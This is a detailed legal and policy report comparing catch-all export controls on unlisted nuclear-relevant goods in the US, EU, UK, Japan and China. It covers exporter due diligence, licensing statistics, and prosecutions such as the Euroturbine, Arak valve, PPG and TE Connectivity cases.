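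Japan used to treat conventional weapons more leniently. The law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2024) explained in May 2024 that exports to most countries, including Russia and China, needed a licence on conventional-weapons grounds only after an official notice. Government advisers had just proposed adding an objective requirement, under which exporters would have to judge the end use themselves, but only for items of high security concern whose end use they could verify.

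Article 12 of China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, contains a catch-all. An exporter must apply for a licence for unlisted goods, technology or services if it knows or should know, or the export control authority has notified it, that they may pose certain risks. These include use in the design, development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, use for terrorism, and harm to China's national security and interests. The last risk extends the control well beyond weapons. State Council regulations in force since December 2024 implement the law for dual-use items.

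"Should know" introduces an objective test, much like the "reasonable person" test that the American bureau proposed and dropped. The word "may" lowers the threshold further. The Chinese rule can therefore cover an exporter that ought to have realised a weapons use was possible, which is close to a suspicion standard, although the rule does not use the word "suspicion".

The table sets out the rules for unlisted items. The last column concerns only the nuclear uses that each system covers.

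| System | Government informs exporter | Exporter knows | Exporter suspects | Nuclear uses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Licence | Licence; "know" includes awareness of a high probability | No separate duty | Explosive activities; unsafeguarded plants; enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water and plutonium fuel even under safeguards |
| EU, 16 states | Licence | Notify the authority, which decides | Licence (in Belgium, only Flanders and Wallonia) | Nuclear weapons and other explosive devices |
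| EU, other 11 states | Licence | Notify the authority, which decides | No duty | Nuclear weapons and other explosive devices |
| United Kingdom | Licence | Licence | Licence, unless reasonable enquiries remove the suspicion | Nuclear weapons and other explosive devices; guidance adds some civil reactors |
| Japan | Licence | Licence if the check on use or user shows a risk | No separate test | Weapons development and related activities, as the 2001 ordinance defines them |
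| China | Licence | Licence; includes what the exporter should know | No separate test, but a possible risk is enough | Design, development, production or use of weapons |

### The order for 100 pumps

The first case is a manufacturer that has only the order to go on. An American firm does not know of a nuclear use, so it needs no licence, as long as it isn't deliberately avoiding the obvious question. A German firm has no duty either. A Czech or Italian firm must decide whether an unnamed plant and a large quantity are grounds for suspecting a weapon, and on these facts alone they probably are not. A British firm is in much the same position, though under official guidance it should treat the vague description as a reason to ask. A Japanese firm can check the trading company against the End User List but cannot check the unnamed plant. A Chinese exporter would struggle to say what it should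 have known.

Now the manufacturer asks, and the trading company declines to name the plant. An engineer remarks that the number and size of the pumps would suit uranium enrichment. The firm has a suspicion, and its duty depends on its country. The Czech and Italian firms need a licence. The British firm may make further enquiries, but if the buyer stays silent, it cannot satisfy itself about the pumps' use and also needs a licence. The German, French and Dutch firms still have no duty under Article 4, because they are not aware that the pumps are for a weapon. They could lawfully ship the pumps unless their governments intervened.

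The American firm's position is less clear. If the engineer's remark makes a nuclear use highly probable, the firm legally knows of that use and must apply. If enrichment is one of several plausible explanations, the firm arguably does not know yet. Ending the conversation there would be dangerous, because the bureau could treat that as avoiding the facts. A Chinese exporter that had heard the engineer would struggle to argue that it could not have been expected to know of a possible risk. In Japan, the exporter's duty depends largely on whether the facts fit the ordinance's definition of a risk.

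Suppose instead that the trading company says truthfully that the pumps are for a declared enrichment plant, which makes fuel for power stations under IAEA safeguards. The American firm now needs a licence, even if it trusts the plant's owners. No EU firm has to notify its authority on this information alone, because the stated use is civil. In the 16 states with a suspicion rule, a firm would need a licence only if it had grounds to doubt the story or to fear that the plant's output might end up in a weapon. A British firm would do well to apply, because the official guidance extends to civil reactors with a risk of diversion, and an enrichment plant is at least as sensitive. The American system is the strictest here because it covers civil enrichment, even though it has no separate duty for suspicion.

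If an e-mail then reveals that the pumps are for a bomb programme, the American, British, Japanese and Chinese firms must apply for a licence, and the EU firms must notify their authorities. The difference hardly matters at that point, because no responsible official would allow the export.

In the last case, the manufacturer again has only the order, but its government has intelligence that the trading company buys for a weapons programme. Once officials inform the manufacturer, it needs a licence in all of these systems, even if it still thinks the pumps are for a food factory. The notice does not bind its competitors, so the trading company can place the same order with one of them unless officials notify them too or publish the buyer's name.

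### Whether suspicion catches more

The case for a suspicion standard is that an honest manufacturer is much more likely to have an unresolved doubt about an order than to be certain of a weapons use that the buyer is hiding. One that does become certain will usually refuse the order anyway, and a dishonest one will not apply for a licence under any rule. A duty that begins with doubt brings the order to officials who can compare it with intelligence and other firms' reports. In the pump example, Czech officials would hear of the order at this stage and German officials might not.

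Differences between EU member states' rules strengthen the argument. A buyer whose order is questioned in Prague can try Munich, where a manufacturer with the same doubts may well report them voluntarily but has no legal duty to. If it does not report them, its government has nothing to share with other member states, and Article 4's arrangements for sharing information help only after a government has imposed a licence requirement.

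The objection is that nobody can say when a doubt becomes "grounds for suspecting". One sign of a suspicious enquiry in the British guidance is that the customer is new to the seller and the seller knows little about them, which is true of many ordinary customers. The SBA Office of Advocacy reported a related concern from the American Bar Association about the milder American proposal, that small firms would apply for licences they did not need, just to be safe, and so delay their shipments. Many such applications would also leave officials less time for the orders that need scrutiny.

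The bureau argued in 2004, from its experience of industry and without figures, that conscientious firms apply for a licence or walk away as soon as they see signs of a weapons use. If so, the legal threshold changes little about their conduct before the sale, and mainly decides which of the less conscientious firms can be held responsible afterwards. The bureau did count 149 businesses and other entities that had applied in 2003 for licences that depend on knowledge of an end use or end-user, so the high-probability standard does prompt some firms to come forward. The count covers all such rules, not just the nuclear one, and leaves out firms that had doubts and shipped anyway.

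Old guidance from the UK DTI, the trade department then responsible for exports, is awkward for supporters of a suspicion rule. It told companies that "very often you will not be in a position to know or suspect" a use in weapons. When a well-prepared buyer names a plausible plant, orders a plausible quantity and gives a real address, a suspicion standard catches no more than a knowledge standard.

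The two EU notices record which laws exist but not how many applications or refusals those laws produced, so they cannot settle the matter. Still, a suspicion rule probably catches more of the clumsy and half-concealed orders, and how much uncertainty it creates depends on what a worried seller is required to do. The British order handles this best, because the seller must enquire and may ship if the answers are satisfactory. Where the seller's only duty is to apply for a licence on suspicion, as in most of the 16 EU states, it has to guess whether its doubt is serious enough and cannot settle the question itself.

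When a buyer conceals the end use well, only official notice can trigger the exporter's duty, and officials must learn of the sale before the goods leave. They learn of sales of listed pumps from licence applications. For unlisted 379 mm pumps, they depend on intelligence, a customs officer who happens to notice the shipment, or a report from another manufacturer that turned the same buyer away.

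## What exporters have to check, and what it costs them

A firm that sells unlisted goods can find out whether it has a duty only by examining its own orders. American exporters follow *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the "Know Your Customer" guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first issued in 1996 and last amended in September 2025. British exporters follow the UK government's guidance on end-use controls for weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Both cover the goods, the buyer and whether the goods suit the buyer.

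### The goods and the buyer

An exporter first classifies the item by comparing it with the control lists. British firms can do this with an online goods checker or ask officials through the control list classification service, according to the UK government. If the item is on a list, the ordinary licensing rules apply.

If an item isn't on the control list, the exporter should note how close it comes to one that is. *The Operation of the WMD End-Use Control*, guidance from the UK's Department of Trade and Industry in the mid-2000s, told exporters that the unlisted goods refused a licence were mostly weaker versions of listed ones. But since 2002 officials had refused a range of goods on nuclear grounds, including industrial generators and general laboratory equipment as well as pumps, valves and vacuum equipment, so an item nowhere near a listed parameter can still be refused a licence.

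The exporter then checks the buyer's name against official lists. According to *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS encourages American firms to research unfamiliar customers thoroughly and to use the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US government lists of foreign parties subject to restrictions. The check should cover everyone in the transaction, including the dealer and the consignee (the first recipient abroad).

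A check that finds nothing against a buyer proves little. In the mid-2000s the DTI named problem end-users only for Iran, and it warned that an organisation missing from that list might still be a concern. It also said that weapons programmes usually buy through organisations that appear to be civilian and very often do have legitimate business. A pharmaceutical company that buys for a weapons laboratory may also make medicines, so the exporter has to ask whether the order itself makes sense.

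### Red flags

A red flag is a feature of an order that should make the seller ask about its real use or user. Many are mismatches between the goods and the stated purpose. BIS gives the examples of equipment built for 120 volts ordered for a country that uses 220, and a case where "a small bakery places an order for several sophisticated lasers". British exporters must consider what the item can do as well as what the customer says it is for. They should also notice when the quantity or performance ordered exceeds what the stated use needs.

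Other red flags concern the buyer's behaviour. BIS warns about orders in which "a freight forwarding firm is listed as the product's final destination". The British list includes a customer who offers an unusually high price or a lump sum in cash, and one who "lacks interest in any spare parts". Lack of interest in spare parts is probably suspicious because a factory expects its pumps to wear out and wants them repaired, while a buyer who plans to pass them on or hide their location would not want the seller's engineers to visit.

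None of these signs proves anything. Many honest customers decline the seller's maintenance service because they have their own staff. The British list also includes orders where the end-user is a military or government research body, and such bodies may be a laboratory instrument maker's best customers. Neither government says how much weight to give each sign or how many are too many.

American exporters at least know when they may stop asking questions. If nothing in the information a firm receives raises a red flag, it may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it. If a flag appears, the firm has to ask about the end use, end-user or destination, then reconsider everything it knows. It may ship if the answers explain the flag. Otherwise it should drop the sale or send BIS the facts, usually as a licence application, and wait. A firm that ships anyway risks a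 finding that it knew about the prohibited use.

Under this arrangement alone, a firm would benefit from never seeing a red flag. BIS therefore tells exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. Deliberately avoiding facts counts as evidence of knowledge, and BIS usually treats a policy of avoidance as grounds for harsher enforcement.

An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's. A firm needs a way to get a salesperson's doubts to a senior manager who can act on them, and BIS may treat the lack of one as self-blinding. MassPoint, an American law firm, explains that BIS holds banks to the same principle when they finance exports.

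The rule against self-blinding bars a firm from blocking information but does not require it to seek information out. A company that takes orders through a web page and asks only for a name, an address and a card number will see few red flags in the normal course of business. BIS encourages such companies to research new customers but does not generally require it.

The guidance also has limited legal force, as it carries a statement that it "does not change or interpret" the regulations. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed deleting that statement and writing the red flags into its planned safe harbour, but it later withdrew the proposal. Overlooking a red flag is therefore probably not an offence in itself, but investigators can use it to show what the firm knew.

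### The buyer's signature

In an end-use statement, the buyer declares who will use the goods and for what. The British version is the end-user undertaking, which an exporter submits when it applies for a standard individual licence. Under the government's *End-user undertaking (EUU) form guidance*, updated in July 2025, the end-user completes the form and one of its authorised officials signs it. The form describes the items in plain English and gives the quantities. The exporter must apply for the licence within six months of the signature, and the details on the form and the application must match.

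Sales through dealers are harder to cover. If a dealer already has orders for the goods, each customer signs its own undertaking and the exporter makes a separate application for each customer. If the dealer is buying for stock, it signs the undertaking itself and completes an extra section. Nobody yet knows who the final users will be, so the undertaking can record only the dealer's intentions.

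A signed end-use statement commits the buyer to details, such as an address, a quantity and a named process, that officials can compare with other information. This makes it useful even though a buyer for a weapons programme will probably sign whatever the seller puts in front of it. Asking for a statement can also expose a reluctance to give information about the end use, which both countries treat as a red flag. A seller of unlisted goods can ask for a written assurance before deciding whether to apply for a licence, and the British guidance lists such assurances among the records the seller should keep.

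### Asking the government

A British exporter that is still unsure can submit the name of an overseas organisation to the government's End-User Advisory Service. Officials then say whether they have concerns about the organisation in connection with WMD or military use. If they do, they send a "Concerns" letter recommending that the exporter apply for a licence. According to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026), officials completed 9,827 enquiries in 2025 and sent 1,085 such letters, about one for every nine enquiries.

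The service gives no opinion on the order itself. Under *Military end-use controls*, the British guidance updated in May 2026, officials look at the end-user, not at the type of item or its purpose. For example, a small British valve-maker might ask about a foreign university after hearing from a technician there that the valves are going to a different site, behind a military fence. Officials may have no concerns about the university, but the valve-maker would still have reason for concern about the site.

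Under *NTE 2023/21* (2023), a British notice to exporters, a firm that knows or suspects that an export is for WMD use must notify the authorities, regardless of any advice it has received. That advice also goes out of date. Under the notice, exporters should treat a "Concerns" letter as valid for 12 months. A "No Concerns" reply is unlikely to change within six months unless there is a significant change to the organisation, such as new directors or a new delivery address.

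In the mid-2000s, British exporters could send the DTI a "rating enquiry" that covered both the goods and the end-user. The department answered about 90 per cent of these enquiries within ten working days. The answer was not binding and applied only to the export it described, but customs officers were less likely to detain goods that came with one. Today exporters ask the classification service about the goods and the advisory service about the user. A firm that wants officials to judge both together can apply for a licence.

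### Waiting for a decision

When a British exporter applies for a licence, the Department for Business and Trade decides, with advice mainly from the foreign and defence ministries. They consider whether the destination has a weapons programme, how useful the item would be to that programme, whether the programme is known to want such goods, and whether the stated use is credible. Doubts about the end-user's intentions can be enough for a refusal. If an adviser recommends refusal, the departments meet to discuss the case.

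Meanwhile the seller may not send the goods to that customer. It cannot use an open general licence, a standing permission for routine exports, because these do not cover sales subject to the WMD end-use control. It can still sell the same goods to other customers about whom it has no concerns. If the goods have already reached the port, customs officers may hold them. Under the military end-use control, an exporter that officials have informed still needs a licence to send the same items to the same user later, even if it withdraws its application.

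The government aims to decide 70 per cent of standard applications within 20 working days and 99 per cent within 60. In 2025 it decided 53 per cent and 91 per cent within those times on its new online system, and it has met the 60-day target only twice since introducing it in 2013. Some exporters wait longer than these figures suggest, because the count excludes days when officials are waiting for information from the exporter and, on the new system, restarts whenever the exporter amends the application.

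The report gives no separate waiting times for catch-all cases, though exporters are warned that military end-use applications can take longer than those for listed goods. The DTI published a comparable figure for 2004, when it finished 75 per cent of applications for unlisted goods within 20 working days. An exporter can appeal against a refusal to a senior official not involved in the original decision. Officials decided 91 appeals in 2025 and overturned four refusals.

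Exporters need to keep records at every stage, because any later dispute will be about what the firm knew on the day it shipped. If the valve-maker asked about the military fence and received a convincing explanation, it needs to record the question, the answer and why it accepted the answer. Otherwise, investigators will see only that there was a warning sign and the firm shipped anyway.

### What the figures show

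The UK publishes how often it refuses licences under its catch-all controls. The military control in the table covers unlisted goods for armed forces, police and security services in countries under embargo, including China.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals under the WMD catch-all | 77 | 33 | 34 |
| Refusals under the military end-use catch-all | 447 | 296 | 194 |
| "Concerns" letters from the advisory service | 1,358 | 905 | 1,085 |

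The WMD figures include chemical and biological weapons and missiles, so purely nuclear refusals must be fewer still. One refusal can also have several grounds. The recent trend is uncertain because problems extracting data from the new system affected the government's statistics from 2023 to early 2025. The longer-term fall in refusals is clearer, since the DTI refused 270 licences under the WMD control in 2002–04, about 90 a year.

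There are far more "Concerns" letters than refusals, so most letters probably did not lead to a refusal. Some exporters will have received a licence and others will have dropped the sale, but the published figures do not separate these two groups. They also leave out firms that turned a customer away without contacting the government.

Information on the EU is thinner. Cooley, an international law firm, notes in *EU Report Provides Key Industry Insights Into Export Controls on Dual-Use Items* (2025) that licensing information is not public and that there is little transparency about how member states apply the rules. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives combined figures for 2024, in which "other" and unlisted goods made up 8 per cent of the value of individual and general export licences. The number of firms that applied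 or were refused can't be worked out from that share. Veronica Vella, a doctoral researcher at the University of Liège, noted that some data in an earlier edition were estimates because not all member states collect and publish them. For the United States, the count of 149 businesses and other entities that applied under the knowledge-based rules dates from 2003.

### Who does the intelligence work

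Exporters can reasonably complain that a catch-all makes them do the state's intelligence work without access to what the state knows. The DTI admitted that exporters often could not know of a weapons use, and told them that usually "neither we nor the exporter know at the outset" whether an export is likely to be for one. But it generally did not publish the names of end-users to whom it had refused exports, so a firm could spend days investigating a buyer that officials had already turned down.

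This cost is probably higher for small firms relative to their sales, because learning the rules and setting up a procedure takes about as much effort for ten export orders a year as for a thousand, and a large company can employ a specialist. The checks can also be demanding. Under one American red flag, an exporter that knows a foreign party has an owner on certain restricted lists must work out what percentage that owner holds. If it cannot, it must obtain a licence where the rules require one. BIS has suspended this red flag until November 2026.

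The evidence on small firms is indirect. The licensing tables in the British annual report do not separate small firms from large ones, and they record waiting times but not what firms spend on checks. The DTI once offered its end-use advisory service by invitation only, to exporters that had a proven compliance record and would otherwise have sent in many enquiries. This must have favoured established companies. Today's service is open to any exporter but has been slow at times. *Further acknowledgement of delays at ECJU*, from GAMBICA, a trade association for makers of instruments and laboratory equipment, described the 2023 notice as an attempt to get applicants to reduce the licensing unit's workload.

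Firms also have some intelligence of their own. A valve-maker knows what a normal order for its valves looks like, and it talks to the customer, which officials usually do not. Governments know more about the buyer's connections. Advisory services and official notices let each side share what it knows. British exporters make thousands of enquiries a year, which suggests they find the exchange useful. In the United States, BIS checks end uses abroad and examines the parties to proposed exports as part of licensing.

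Britain's newest end-use control leaves more of the checking to the government. The government's *Sanctions End-Use Controls* (April 2026) explains a licence requirement for goods that might reach a sanctioned country, at present mainly Russia, through a third country. The rule covers only goods outside the strategic control lists and the older end-use controls. An exporter needs a licence only after the government informs it in writing that a particular shipment or transaction is at risk of diversion. Previously, officials who suspected such a shipment could warn the exporter, but the exporter was free to send the goods anyway.

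In one of the government's illustrative cases, customs officers stop industrial cooling systems on their way to a distributor in Central Asia. Officials inform the company that it needs a licence because the goods will probably go on to a sanctioned Russian organisation, and then refuse the licence. The requirement applies whether or not the company suspected its distributor. In another case, an exporter of precision electronics gives clear information about the end use and gets its licence.

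Even so, the exporter keeps much of the burden. It must still carry out due diligence, and sanctions law forbids indirect supply whether or not a notice arrives. An exporter that receives a notice needs evidence about its customer to satisfy officials that its goods are not bound for a sanctioned destination. A firm that is worried before any notice arrives cannot apply for a licence and get an answer, as the valve-maker can when it has similar doubts about a nuclear use. The government advises such a firm to investigate further and consider abandoning the sale.

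A rule that applies only when officials notify the exporter also depends on officials identifying the shipment before it leaves the country. Sanctioned goods often move in repeated consignments, so officials can learn from trade data and stop a later one. But a weapons programme may need a particular set of valves only once, and the manufacturer may be the first to notice something odd about the order. That is a good reason to keep the seller's own duty in nuclear trade. The government could make the duty easier to meet by setting a deadline for replies from the advisory service, which currently has none.

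## How breaches are found and punished

Customs officers have little to notice when an exporter sends unlisted goods to a weapons programme without a licence. The shipping papers accurately describe ordinary valves or wire, and the named buyer may be a dealer in a third country. In *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bauer and Bromley (2019) reported that cases under catch-all rules were rare in the European Union and that several member states had little or no experience of prosecuting any export control offence.

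### How a case starts

In most EU states the customs authority is the first to detect breaches, although its main work is collecting revenue and checking imports. Most consignments stay in sealed containers and officers never see them. Officers use risk profiling to choose the few they examine, based on features such as the type of goods, the route, the buyer, or an earlier licence refusal. A profile built around listed goods will miss a crate of unlisted valves unless the exporter or the buyer has already attracted attention.

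Even listed goods get through. Between May 2014 and December 2016, three Belgian companies sent Syria 168 tonnes of isopropanol, an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin, without the required licence. They declared it under a code for uncontrolled goods. Syrian Archive, a human rights group, spotted the trade in United Nations statistics. When it contacted Belgian customs, it learned that a criminal investigation had already begun. An internal audit later found that customs staff had skipped several of the required physical checks.

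Investigators often learn of a breach from sources other than border checks. Of the cases below, one investigation began with intelligence, another with a fall in a company's licence applications, and a third with complaints to the company's compliance office. Governments also ask businesses for help. In a digest of cases from the mid-2010s, BIS called exporters "our eyes and ears" because they receive the suspicious enquiries, and it takes tips online and by telephone. A manufacturer that turns a buyer away is well placed to warn officials that the buyer will try a competitor. None of the accounts of these cases attributes the discovery of a breach to such a warning, though investigators may prefer not to reveal an informant.

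### What the prosecution has to prove

For a listed pump, a prosecutor has to show that the pump meets the listed parameters and that the defendant exported it without a licence. The defence may dispute the measurements, but an expert can check them. For the unlisted 379 mm pump, the prosecutor has to prove the unlicensed export, connect it with a weapons programme, and show either that the exporter knew of the connection or that officials had told it to apply for a licence.

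Evidence of the pump's real use is in the buyer's country, and Bauer and Bromley think it virtually impossible to obtain evidence from a state whose programme is the cause of concern. To prove what the exporter knew, prosecutors need evidence from its files and its employees' memories. German prosecutors can also use intercepted calls and messages, but British courts do not admit them.

Some countries do not require prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the law. A Dutch prosecutor has to show that the defendant meant to export the goods, but not that the defendant knew the export was illegal. A Swedish prosecutor may have to show both. The Dutch rule helps prosecutors less when the goods are unlisted. Ignorance of the catch-all is no defence for a Dutch pump-maker, but if it honestly believed that the pumps were for a food factory and had received no notice, it did not need a licence.

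Official notice is easier to prove than the exporter's own awareness, but it can fail as evidence. Prosecutors have had trouble when officials could not show that the notice letter had arrived. A court may find the wording too vague, or doubt that the person on trial ever saw a letter addressed to the company. The notice may also rest on intelligence that an agency does not want to disclose, or that another country supplied on condition that it not be shared. Dutch courts accept intelligence only when other evidence supports it.

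Stopping goods before they leave the country can prevent a prosecution. Britain and Germany punish attempted illegal exports, but where the law covers only completed exports, officials who hold a shipment may have no charge to bring. They can instead let the goods leave under surveillance, but this is risky, and some states lack the resources to do it.

Prosecutors can avoid many of these problems if the buyer is under an embargo, a government's restriction on trade with a named country or organisation. The American Entity List, which BIS publishes, has a similar effect because exporters need a licence to send even unlisted goods to many of the foreign organisations it names. Under either kind of rule, the prosecutor has to show who the buyer was, but not what the buyer meant to do with the goods. Most of the cases below rest on an embargo or the Entity List.

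### Turbine parts and a catch-all notice

Euroturbine, a Dutch supplier of gas turbines, depended largely on sales to Iran. It applied for licences to send turbine components there, and the Dutch government refused. On 10 February 2009 the government also sent the company a catch-all notice, after Dutch intelligence services had reported that the Iranian energy ministry and associated companies were involved in work that could contribute to the spread of weapons.

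The company went on selling compressors, ovens, moulds, blades and control panels to firms connected with the Iranian government. It moved them through shell companies in Bahrain, France, Germany, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Dutch intelligence service passed information to Dutch financial investigators, and police arrested the director and two employees in 2010. The trial did not begin until 2018, mainly because the transactions were complex and the Dutch needed help from other countries.

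The defendants challenged the legality of the catch-all and the way officials had used it. In February 2019 the court rejected both arguments and convicted the company and all three people. Euroturbine is the clearest catch-all conviction among the SIPRI case studies, and the notice was a large part of why the prosecution succeeded. After February 2009 prosecutors did not have to establish what the company believed about Iranian power stations, because officials had told it that it needed a licence. Its later use of shell companies made an innocent explanation hard to defend.

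### Valves for the Arak reactor

In 2007 an Iranian buyer, Hossein Tanideh, approached Rudolf Mayer, the owner of the German company MIT-Weimar, for valves. They were for MITEC, the company responsible for building Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak. Reactors of this type can produce plutonium for weapons. Mayer and three other men supplied valves in 2010 and 2011 and declared them as exports to Azerbaijan and Turkey. MITEC was by then on the EU's Iran embargo list, and the charges were based on that embargo.

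The catch-all was still an issue at the trial. The German licensing office, BAFA, had warned Mayer by letter and telephone that Iran was trying to buy such goods and that unlisted items might need a licence. Mayer replied that he had received no relevant enquiries, although he had already signed supply contracts and shipped samples. BAFA believed him and sent no formal refusal. The defendants argued that the exports were therefore not forbidden. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the informal warnings were enough to inform a firm that an embargoed buyer might target it.

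That ruling probably would not have saved a case that relied only on the catch-all. BAFA's warnings were general, whereas a catch-all charge would have required either a notice about a particular export or proof that Mayer knew of a weapons purpose. Bauer and Bromley conclude that officials should send clear notifications and keep detailed records of them. They do not say how investigators discovered the shipments.

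An Indian firm had also sent valves to Tanideh's company in Turkey. The Indian authorities investigated and concluded that the firm had broken no Indian law, because it did not know the valves would go on to Iran. Turkish police arrested Tanideh in January 2013, but in 2019 Germany's extradition request was still unfulfilled and his whereabouts were unknown.

### Spanish machine tools

In April 2014 Spain's Civil Guard arrested four people on suspicion of trying to export two metal-forming machines to Iran. The machines could have made missile shells or parts for gas centrifuges. Spanish officers had noticed them moving from the United Kingdom to Spain during other export control operations, in cooperation with British customs and London's Metropolitan Police. The authorities believed the route through Spain was meant to hide the real destination.

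The charges were smuggling, money laundering and membership of a criminal organisation, based on breaches of EU sanctions on Iran and the dual-use regulation. It is unclear from the SIPRI account whether the machines were on the control list, so the case cannot count as an example of a catch-all control. More than five years after the arrests, the case had not come to trial.

An earlier Spanish investigation began when officials noticed that Fluval, a company in the Basque Country, was submitting fewer export applications than before. They found that it was shipping valves made of Inconel 625, a nickel alloy, to Iran through front companies in the United Arab Emirates. In 2015 a court in Bilbao convicted the company and its owner, who appealed. This method works only for firms that used to apply for licences, because it relies on a change in their record.

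### Paint for a Pakistani power station

In January 2006 PPG Paints Trading, the Shanghai subsidiary of the American manufacturer PPG Industries, agreed to supply epoxy paint and thinner for Chashma 2, a nuclear power station under construction in Pakistan. The paint met an industry standard for use in reactors but was on no control list. American exporters still needed a licence to supply it because BIS had put the plant's owner, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, on the Entity List in November 1998, after Pakistan's first nuclear test.

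The Commerce Department refused PPG Industries a licence in June 2006. According to BIS's *Order Relating to PPG Paints Trading (Shanghai) Co., Ltd*, PPG's subsidiary met its customer, a Chinese construction company called Huaxing, a week after hearing of the refusal, and they agreed to send the paint through a Chinese distributor. The subsidiary then told its American parent that the paint was for a power station in China.

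Investigators had unusually full evidence that the subsidiary knew a license was required and had been refused. Huaxing had told it in January that it had "tried to apply for a license 5 times and had failed each time". The subsidiary had also helped to prepare PPG's own application. The day after the subsidiary heard of the refusal, one of its employees wrote to PPG's management that the company now had little chance of winning work on Chinese nuclear plants, because the customer was the same. The prospect of that work may explain why the subsidiary took such a risk for three shipments that brought in only $32,319, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign Subsidiary of PPG Industries, Inc. Pleads Guilty* (2010). The announcement does not explain how the government found out about the shipments.

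The subsidiary's former managing director, Xun Wang, pleaded guilty a year later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Managing Director of PPG Paints Trading (Shanghai) Co., Ltd, Pleads Guilty* (2011) reports that, according to her plea documents, she and others deliberately concealed the destination from the parent company. PPG Industries still paid a civil penalty of $750,000. BIS's charges against it included exporting and attempting to export without a licence, and neither charge depends on the exporter knowing the true buyer. That is a large advantage for investigators, who without the Entity List would have had to use the nuclear catch-all. The catch-all covers power reactors only if they are outside IAEA safeguards, so investigators would have had to prove facts about the plant as well as the seller's knowledge.

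### How BIS shows a "high probability"

American law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. A settlement announced on 15 August 2024 shows what evidence BIS uses to establish such knowledge. BIS (2024) imposed a $5.8 million penalty on TE Connectivity, a maker of electronic components, and its Hong Kong affiliate. Between 2015 and 2019 they sent China $1.74 million of wires, circuit-board connectors, and pressure and temperature scanners, all unlisted. The buyers worked on hypersonic missiles, drones and military electronics. The case involved no nuclear end use, but the nuclear rule uses the same definition of knowledge.

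The 79 charges in BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* fall into three groups:

| Charges | Rule | Value of goods | Did BIS allege knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Entity List | $687,568 | Yes |
| 25 | Entity List | $1,025,197 | No |
| 5 | Drone end-use catch-all | $34,509 | Yes |

The five catch-all charges concern general-purpose wire. BIS's evidence was that TE's sales staff in China had promoted its products for use in drones. BIS did not name the buyers, whom TE itself had not identified. The drone rule made the charges easier to support, because it requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item will go into a drone in certain countries, including China, but cannot determine the drone's range. The nuclear catch-all has no equivalent provision, so a salesperson's promotion of pumps for "process plants" would be much weaker evidence.

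For the 49 Entity List charges that allege knowledge, BIS relied on what the sales staff did and what distributors told them. From 2012 a sales director had instructed staff to refer to certain customers, including Chinese state-owned military companies, by number so that compliance officers in the United States would not see their names. Some distributors named the real customer when they asked for a price, and others supplied false end-use certificates. The certificates are weaker evidence than the price enquiries because staff and distributors also used false ones to get legal sales approved faster. An approved name on a certificate might therefore hide a missile institute or an ordinary factory.

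BIS did not allege knowledge in the other 25 charges. A Hong Kong distributor had deceived TE about sales to the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a missile research body, by calling it "Mianyang" for years and meeting its staff in nearby hotels so that TE's account manager never saw the site. BIS argued that TE should have known anyway, because the centre's name appeared in distributors' reports to TE's sales staff. TE's screening also failed to match "NPU North West Poly Tech University" with Northwestern Polytechnical University, which was on the list. TE was liable for these sales whether or not it had noticed, which would not have been the case under an end-use catch-all.

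TE learned of the problem internally. Its compliance system received allegations in October 2017. Two years later the Hong Kong distributor accidentally revealed the deception in an e-mail and asked two TE employees to help hide it. One of them reported the request, and TE then disclosed the sales to BIS. Because TE settled, no judge decided whether the evidence amounted to knowledge, and the charges remain allegations.

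On 10 July 2024, five weeks before the settlement, BIS published guidance on the letters it sends to exporters about risky customers. According to Arnold & Porter's *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* (2024), a "red flag" letter gives the recipient knowledge of a high probability that a violation may occur. Unlike an official notice, the letter does not impose a licence requirement. But a firm that receives the letter and ships without further enquiry can hardly claim that it suspected nothing, so BIS can now supply some of the evidence of knowledge by sending one.

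The guidance played no part in proving the TE case, since the sales had ended in 2019. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* (2024), by the lawyer Michael Huneke, presents the settlement as a warning that ordinary goods can fall under the catch-alls. That is legally correct, but the catch-all accounted for only 2 per cent of the value of the goods, so the settlement better illustrates the reach of the Entity List.

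### Penalties

The maximum sentence for the same conduct varies widely between countries. In 2019 a deliberate breach could bring up to 3 years in prison in Cyprus, 15 in Germany and 30 in France, while Slovakia had no prison sentences for export control offences. Britain's strict-liability offence, which does not require proof of intent, carried at most six months in prison and a fine of three times the value of the goods. Prosecutors had to bring the case within six months of the offence, which is a short time for a complicated investigation.

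In the United States, the maximum civil penalty in 2024 was the greater of $364,992 per violation and twice the value of the transaction. TE's maximum for its 79 charges was therefore at least $28.8 million, and it paid about a fifth of that. BIS attributes the reduction to the company's disclosure and cooperation.

| Case | Rule | Companies | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euroturbine, Netherlands, 2019 | Catch-all notice | €500,000; Bahrain affiliate €350,000 | Director: 12 months in prison, 11 of them suspended. Two employees: 8 months, 7 suspended. All three: community service |
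| Arak valves, Germany, 2013 | EU embargo on Iran | None; German law did not allow the prosecution of companies | Four men: from 18 months' probation to 4 years in prison; fines of up to €250,000 |
| Fluval, Spain, 2015 (under appeal in 2019) | EU sanctions on Iran | €5 million | Owner: 2 years in prison and €3 million |
| PPG and Huaxing, United States, 2010–12 | Entity List | PPG companies $3.75 million; Huaxing $3 million | Former managing director: $200,000 and a five-year ban on dealing in US exports; criminal sentence pending in 2011 |
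| TE Connectivity, United States, 2024 | Entity List; drone catch-all | $5.8 million | None in the settlement |

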